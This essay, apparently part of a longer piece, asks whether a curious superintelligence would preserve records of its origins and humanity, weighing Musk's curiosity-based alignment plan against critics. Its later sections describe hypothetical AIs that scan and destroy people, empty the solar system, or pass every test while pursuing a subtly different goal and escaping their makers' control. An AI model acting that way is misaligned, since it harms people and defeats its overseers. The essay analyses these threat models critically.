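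Biologists call the greater curiosity of captive animals the captivity effect. Wild and zoo orangutans have much the same brains, so a difference in inborn intelligence is unlikely to explain it. In the forest, an unknown fruit may be poisonous, an unknown object may be a trap, and looking for food takes up much of the day. A zoo orangutan has regular meals, no predators and plenty of free time. It has also seen people handle strange objects without coming to harm.

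Like Bostrom's agent with expert advice, wild orangutans can get by with little exploration of their own. A young orangutan stays with its mother for years and learns what to eat largely by watching her.

The captivity effect is also some evidence for the drive claim. Orangutans explore more in zoos, where they are fed regardless of what they learn. If they explored only to get something else they wanted, many of them should explore less there. The most likely explanation is that orangutans have a curiosity drive that danger and hunger suppress in the wild. Another possible explanation is that keepers often hide food in new objects to entertain their animals, which gives an orangutan that has learned this a practical reason to investigate.

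Exploration may in turn make the animals more capable. In *Orientation Toward Humans Predicts Cognitive Performance in Orang-utans* (2017), Laura Damerius and colleagues tested 103 captive orangutans with different upbringings. Those that took more interest in an unfamiliar person explored in more varied ways and did better on a problem-solving task. The researchers suggest that experience with people made some orangutans more curious, and that curiosity gave them the experience they needed to solve the task. As with the children in Mauritius, the proposed explanation is that curiosity increased ability. So finding that a zoo orangutan was more curious and better at puzzles than a wild one would not show that its intelligence had made it curious.

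### Why evolved animals are a poor guide to machines

A correlation among animals reflects the process that made them, and it may not hold in things made another way. For example, larger mammal species tend to live longer, but we wouldn't use that to predict how long a lorry will last.

Evolution would tend to favour intelligence and curiosity in the same species, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and is of little use to an animal that never learns. An animal also has to do much of its learning with one body in one lifetime. Selection for success can then turn a useful kind of exploration into a drive. An AI, by contrast, can start with what others have already learned. Its developers can also improve its abilities without making it explore more, as happened when Ye and colleagues trained language models on tasks.

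Counting species also overstates the evidence. If fifty species of monkey are both clever and curious, they may all have inherited both traits from one ancestor, which would make them closer to one example than fifty. The human correlations are weak and cover only the range of human intelligence. Even a strong correlation within that range might not hold far beyond it.

The best argument for using animals as evidence is that intelligence has evolved more than once. Octopuses handle unfamiliar objects and sometimes even seem to play with them, although their last common ancestor with people lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. If intelligence and curiosity arose together in such distantly related animals, shared ancestry is a less likely explanation. But an octopus, like an ape, has to find its own food in a changing world. It also gets little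 or no help from its parents, since its mother usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch. Octopuses are therefore good evidence that curiosity helps clever animals that must learn for themselves, but much weaker evidence about machines that don't have to.

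## Whether an advanced AI would keep records of its origins

An advanced AI could read much of what its makers wrote. Its origin records are the information about how it came to be: its training data and code, its makers' intentions, and human history and biology. Some people hope that a curious AI would treasure these records and the people they describe.

A reason for an AI to acquire records of its origins isn't necessarily a reason to keep them, or to preserve the people they describe. Someone might borrow a biography from a library without wanting to own it, or own it without wanting to help its subject.

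Acquiring records is the easiest part to predict. Developers already train language models on a large part of what people have written, and an AI that deals with people has practical reasons to learn more about them. But a network can store only a few bits per parameter, so training doesn't leave a model with a copy of all the text it was trained on, and the originals survive only if someone keeps them elsewhere.

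### Why novelty runs out

Suppose that developers reward an AI for learning progress, the fall in its prediction error. Let $e_0$ be its error on a set of records before it studies them, and $e_t$ its error after $t$ sessions. Each session earns it $e_{t-1}-e_t$, so $T$ sessions earn it

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_{t-1}-e_t)=e_0-e_T\le e_0$$

An AI rewarded for reducing its error can earn at most $e_0$, its starting error, from records of its origins, however long it keeps them. If its error falls from 10 to 2 and stays there, it has earned 8, and it could then delete the records without losing any of that reward. A drive for information gain has the same limit, since records that an AI fully understands can't reduce its uncertainty.

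An AI may take a long time to learn everything it can from a record of its origins. A computer can read the letters of a genome in seconds, but biologists have spent decades studying how those letters build a liver and are far from finished. A novelty drive gives an AI a reason to keep a record for as long as it has more to learn from it. A more capable AI would learn faster, so it would tend to lose this reason sooner.

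Schmidhuber expects AIs' interest in life to run out in this way. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he wrote that life would hold the attention of some AIs at least until they fully understood it. In the *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicted that they would then find other AIs more informative. According to VoiceRank's description of another interview, he argues that AI scientists will be fascinated by their origins and motivated to protect life. Fascination would explain why they studied the records, but they would need another reason to protect anything once they had learned what they wanted to know.

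An AI would have a reason to keep records of its origins if it valued them for their own sake, as families value letters they know by heart. It might learn to value them this way from human writing, which is full of people who care about the past, or from developers who trained it to care. Nobody has shown that either method would work reliably on a superintelligence. An AI that didn't value the records themselves would keep them only if it expected to use them.

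### What an AI might use the records for

One use for such records is finding the AI's own faults. Musk told Patel that xAI was working on debuggers that could trace an AI's mistake to its source, whether that was the original training text, a later stage of training or an error in reinforcement learning. An AI that maintained itself could do the same, and it could trace more of its mistakes if it still had the data and logs from its training.

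An advanced AI might also want to know where its goals came from. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with 200 strange desires. Training instilled one of them, a liking for code that uses memory elegantly, because it once served a goal the AI has since outgrown. Training records could reveal this history, but the AI wouldn't necessarily change after learning it. People don't stop liking sugar when they learn that their ancestors evolved the taste because sweet food was scarce. The history would matter more to an AI that cared what its makers had intended, or one that couldn't tell which of two conflicting goals was really its own.

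An AI would need only a small archive to diagnose its own faults. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes each, they would take up 60 terabytes and fit on $900 worth of hard drives at $15 a terabyte. The AI would also need its code and logs, but not the genomes of eight billion people. After it had redesigned itself many times, recent logs would probably be more useful for diagnosis than the original data.

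Human history might also help an AI predict the behaviour of other intelligent species, or the machines they built, if it ever met any. Humanity would be its only example of a species that evolved and then built AI, but one example is much more useful than none. Suppose the AI starts with no idea how common some trait is among civilisations, such as keeping agreements with strangers. By Laplace's rule of succession, it should assign a probability of 1/2 to the next civilisation having the trait. One example with the trait raises this to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4.

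Records of another million people wouldn't count as a second example, because all people belong to the same species. But human history includes some partly independent trials, since people on different continents invented farming and writing separately. The AI would therefore have a reason to keep a varied sample of human history, but little reason to keep a record of everyone.

Someone else might want the records even if the AI didn't. Soares, who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, has acknowledged that it might first store human minds to sell to aliens. Selling records in this way would require a buyer who believed they were genuine and couldn't get them more cheaply elsewhere. Since copying a file costs almost nothing, the price would fall quickly once several sellers had it.

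An AI might also consult the records to judge whether it is in a simulation. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if advanced civilisations run enough simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours live in one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he suggested that an AI that took this possibility seriously might try to please whoever was running the simulation. Human history would be its main evidence about what kinds of simulations a civilisation runs and why.

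Musk told Patel that simulators stop running boring simulations, so the interesting ones survive. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies that people should act as if they aren't in a simulation, because most of the value of their decisions lies in the worlds where they aren't. That is a good reason not to make large sacrifices for imagined simulators, but keeping an archive might require only a very small sacrifice. Suppose an AI thinks its world is equally likely to be real or simulated. If keeping the archive would reduce what the AI could achieve in the real world by a trillionth, it is still worthwhile as long as the AI would gain more than that amount in a simulation.

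But the AI would have to know that the simulators wanted it to keep the archive. If they were equally likely to reward it for deleting everything, the two possibilities would cancel out.

### Keeping what nobody can recreate

An AI that sees no use for a record today might find one later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem: whether to build on a piece of wilderness. They showed that if building is irreversible and the decision-maker will learn more later, she should be more reluctant to build than a simple comparison of expected benefits would suggest, even if she doesn't mind risk. The extra value of waiting is often called option value.

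For example, suppose an AI is deciding whether to delete the only copy of a record. Storing it costs 1 this year. Next year the AI will find out whether the record is useful, which has a 5% chance. A useful record is worth 100, but keeping it after this year costs another 10. If the AI had to decide now whether to keep the record for good, it would delete it, because it would pay 11 for something worth 5 on average. If it can wait a year and then decide, it will pay the further 10 only for a useful record. Its expected gain is then

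$$-1 + 0.05\times(100-10) = 3.5$$

so it should keep the record for now. More generally, if storage costs $k$ until the AI learns the answer and $K$ afterwards, and the record has a chance $p$ of being worth $v$ (where $v$ is more than $K$), waiting beats deleting whenever $p(v-K)$ is greater than $k$.

Option value gives an AI a reason to keep unique records that it has no plan to use, even if it has no fondness for the past. This reason depends on the AI expecting to learn something that could change its decision. If an AI had already learned nearly everything it ever would, it could judge now whether a record was useful and delete it if it wasn't.

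Living people are even harder to recreate than their records, so option value gives an AI some reason to keep them too. But a detailed scan might preserve much of what the AI expected to need with fewer resources. The fact that losing people is irreversible therefore isn't enough alone to show that the AI would keep them.

### Reasons to throw records away

An AI may need to keep only a summary. To estimate how common something is among people to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, it needs a random sample of about 9,600 people, whether the population is eight million or eight billion. More than 99.999% of an archive of all eight billion people would be unnecessary for that estimate.

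But a summary includes only what its writer thought was important. Officers on British warships recorded the weather in their logbooks because it mattered to the voyage, and climate scientists now use those entries to study how the weather has changed over the past century or more. If someone had shortened each logbook to a list of ports, the scientists would not have those weather records. A superintelligence would write better summaries than people do, but it would still have to guess what it might want to know in the future.

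Records can also mislead. A company's published account of what it wants from an AI may differ from what its staff were trying to build, and an AI that relied on it would misunderstand its own design. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a loose Chinese adaptation of an October 2026 podcast, Musk has a related worry that a superintelligence might absorb the hostile outlook of the many stories in which AI destroys humanity. That is a reason to leave some stories out of the training data, but developers could still keep them in an archive.

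Others could also use the records against the AI. A rival with the AI's training data and code could build a close copy and search it for inputs that make the original fail. To prevent this, the AI might delete the records, but it could also encrypt them or store them somewhere remote, which would keep most of their value for little extra effort.

### What an archive would cost

The storage needed depends mostly on how much detail the archive contains. A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, so at two bits each, the genomes of 8.2 billion people take about 6.4 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Brain images take far more space. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published 1,400 terabytes of images of about one cubic millimetre of human brain. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger than that sample.

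An AI might instead keep a list of a brain's connections and discard the images. If a brain has 100 trillion connections, a low estimate, and each takes ten bytes to describe, the list takes up one petabyte. Nobody knows whether the list would contain enough information to reconstruct the person.

The table gives the price of storing each archive on hard drives at $15 a terabyte. The last column is for a much denser technology that would store each bit in 100 carbon atoms. This is speculative but not absurd, since DNA uses fewer atoms per bit.

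| What the archive holds | Size | Price on hard drives | Weight as carbon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3's training text | 60 terabytes | $900 | 1 microgram |
| Everyone's genome | 6.4 exabytes | $95 million | 0.1 grams |
| Images of one brain | 1.7 zettabytes (1,700 exabytes) | $25 billion | 27 grams |
| Lists of the connections in everyone's brain | 8,200 zettabytes | $120 trillion | 130 kilograms |
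| Images of everyone's brain | 1.4 × 10³¹ bytes | $2 × 10²⁰ | 220,000 tonnes |

The genome figure counts one set of chromosomes, but people inherit one set from each parent. Storing both sets for everyone would take about 12.7 exabytes and cost $190 million. But people's genomes are nearly identical, and in 2009 researchers reduced one to about four megabytes by storing only its differences from a standard genome. At that size, everyone's genome would fit on about $500,000 worth of drives.

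All these prices are for a single copy. A careful archivist would keep at least two and replace the drives every few years.

Collecting the records would cost far more than storing them. Sequencing everyone's genome would cost $820 billion at $100 each, about the lowest price that sequencing companies advertised in the mid-2020s. Recording a brain also destroys it. The Harvard and Google team cut its sample, which surgeons had removed from a patient, into more than 5,000 slices. To record a whole brain this way, an AI would have to kill the person or wait until they died.

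Storing images of everyone's brain on hard drives would cost nearly two million years of the world's current economic output, so no one could do it today. But an AI that could mine asteroids and build memory out of carbon could store them easily. The asteroid Bennu, about 500 metres across, probably contains fifteen times as much carbon as the archive would need.

If such an AI controlled only the asteroid belt, the archive would take up about one ten-trillionth of its material. Even a slight chance that the records would be useful might justify using that much, although the AI would also need resources to collect and maintain them. An AI that saw no use for the records would have no reason to keep them, however few resources they required.

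### Musk's argument for a curious AI

Musk proposes to keep people safe by making AI curious. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, 2023). He preferred this to programming an AI with a morality, which raises the question of whose morality to choose.

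Musk gave Patel a fuller version of this argument in February 2026. He said that an AI trying to understand the universe will want to see how humanity develops, and so will want it to continue. Patel asked why the AI wouldn't find its own robots more interesting. Musk replied that extra copies of the same robot add little, and that eliminating humanity would make room for only a tiny number of them, while the AI "would then lose the information associated with humanity". He called this a matter of probabilities, and he doesn't expect people to stay in control of a much more intelligent AI.

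Musk repeated the argument in July, when he told *The Economist* that he thought a curious, truth-seeking AI "will foster humanity", according to an automatic transcript on Cockatoo. In the October podcast that 虎嗅网 adapted, he argued that a curious system would see civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution, and that a human society on several planets would be far more informative than a dead universe.

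In December Musk added a practical reason for an AI to keep people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports his suggestion that people could serve as a safeguard if digital minds prove fragile, because people are resilient in Earth's environment. This reason would apply even to an incurious AI, but only until it could make sturdier backups of itself. Another article titled *马斯克最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Musk also wants copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. People could make those copies regardless of an AI's goals.

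Musk is right that a spacefaring AI would give up very little by sparing humanity. Schmidhuber points out that Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. But that alone doesn't give the AI a reason to spare humanity. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky compared the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because it was less than a billionth of his $170 billion.

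Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has often disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares, argued in 2023 that an AI might spare people if it cared about them even very slightly, because doing so would use so few of its resources. He and the other two disagree about whether training would leave an AI with that much concern for people. Musk says an AI wouldn't need any concern for people to spare them, so long as it was curious about them.

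### Studying people without keeping them

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to Musk in 2023 that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually come to harm. He suggested that an AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He also doubted that leaving society intact was an efficient way to study it. The AI might instead dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations.

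Alexander predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy their bodies because they were inconvenient, and use the scans to run simulations, mostly crude ones. It would then simulate other kinds of minds, before losing interest in minds and taking the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. The scans outlast the people in this scenario, but the AI might not keep them once it loses interest in minds.

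Musk's defenders could reply that simulating everyone would take a lot of energy. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that $10^{15}$ calculations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do about that many using around 700 watts, while a person needs about 100 watts from food. Simulating a person on that chip would use about seven times as much energy as feeding one, and faithfully simulating a particular brain might take much more computing power.

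This makes Alexander's scenario less likely for an AI that wants to know exactly what real people will do. But a superintelligence would have better chips, and one that wanted only general principles could simulate a few thousand people roughly instead of everyone in detail.

Living people, unlike an archive, keep doing new things, so an AI with a novelty drive could have a reason to preserve them even after it had exhausted their records. This is probably the best argument for Musk's view, but it holds only while people still surprise the AI in ways it can learn from. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber says superintelligent AIs will be mostly interested in one another, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs. He finds this reassuring, but AIs that ignored people could still harm them by taking the sunlight people depend on.

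People would also have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could do with the same resources. Musk often says people are more interesting than rocks, and Zvi objects that this isn't enough. An AI that found identical robots dull could build robots that were all different. It could also redesign humanity to be as interesting as possible, which might be very unpleasant for people.

An AI can value knowledge for its own sake and still prefer a world with less to know. Zvi writes that if an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to arrange is "nowhere". Alexander similarly suggests that an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system might empty the solar system, leaving nothing to be uncertain about.

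What counts as interesting also depends on the observer. Most people would rather hear about a neighbour's divorce than about soil chemistry, although soil chemistry matters far more to their survival. For an AI to find humanity interesting in the way Musk does, someone would have to give it tastes like his, and no one knows how to specify those tastes or reliably train an AI to have them. Musk's plan was meant to avoid the problem of giving an AI human values, but this is much the same problem. Even an AI with exactly human tastes could be dangerous, because people are fascinated by wars and murders, and an AI that shared this fascination might want more of them.

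Alexander thinks developers couldn't be sure of making an AI curious in the intended way even if they tried. An AI rewarded for curious behaviour might uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons while wanting something slightly different from what its developers wanted. For example, it might be curious about everything that exists but not about anything that doesn't exist yet. It would pass every test, then forbid people to have children because children would only complicate what it was trying to understand.

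He sympathises with Musk's wish not to impose one group's morality on an AI, but would rather build one that follows orders. Musk could order such an AI to be curious and still tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, but he couldn't stop an AI whose only goal was to satisfy its curiosity, even if he changed his mind. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore applies to the AI's makers too, who should be reluctant to make an irreversible choice while they still have much to learn.
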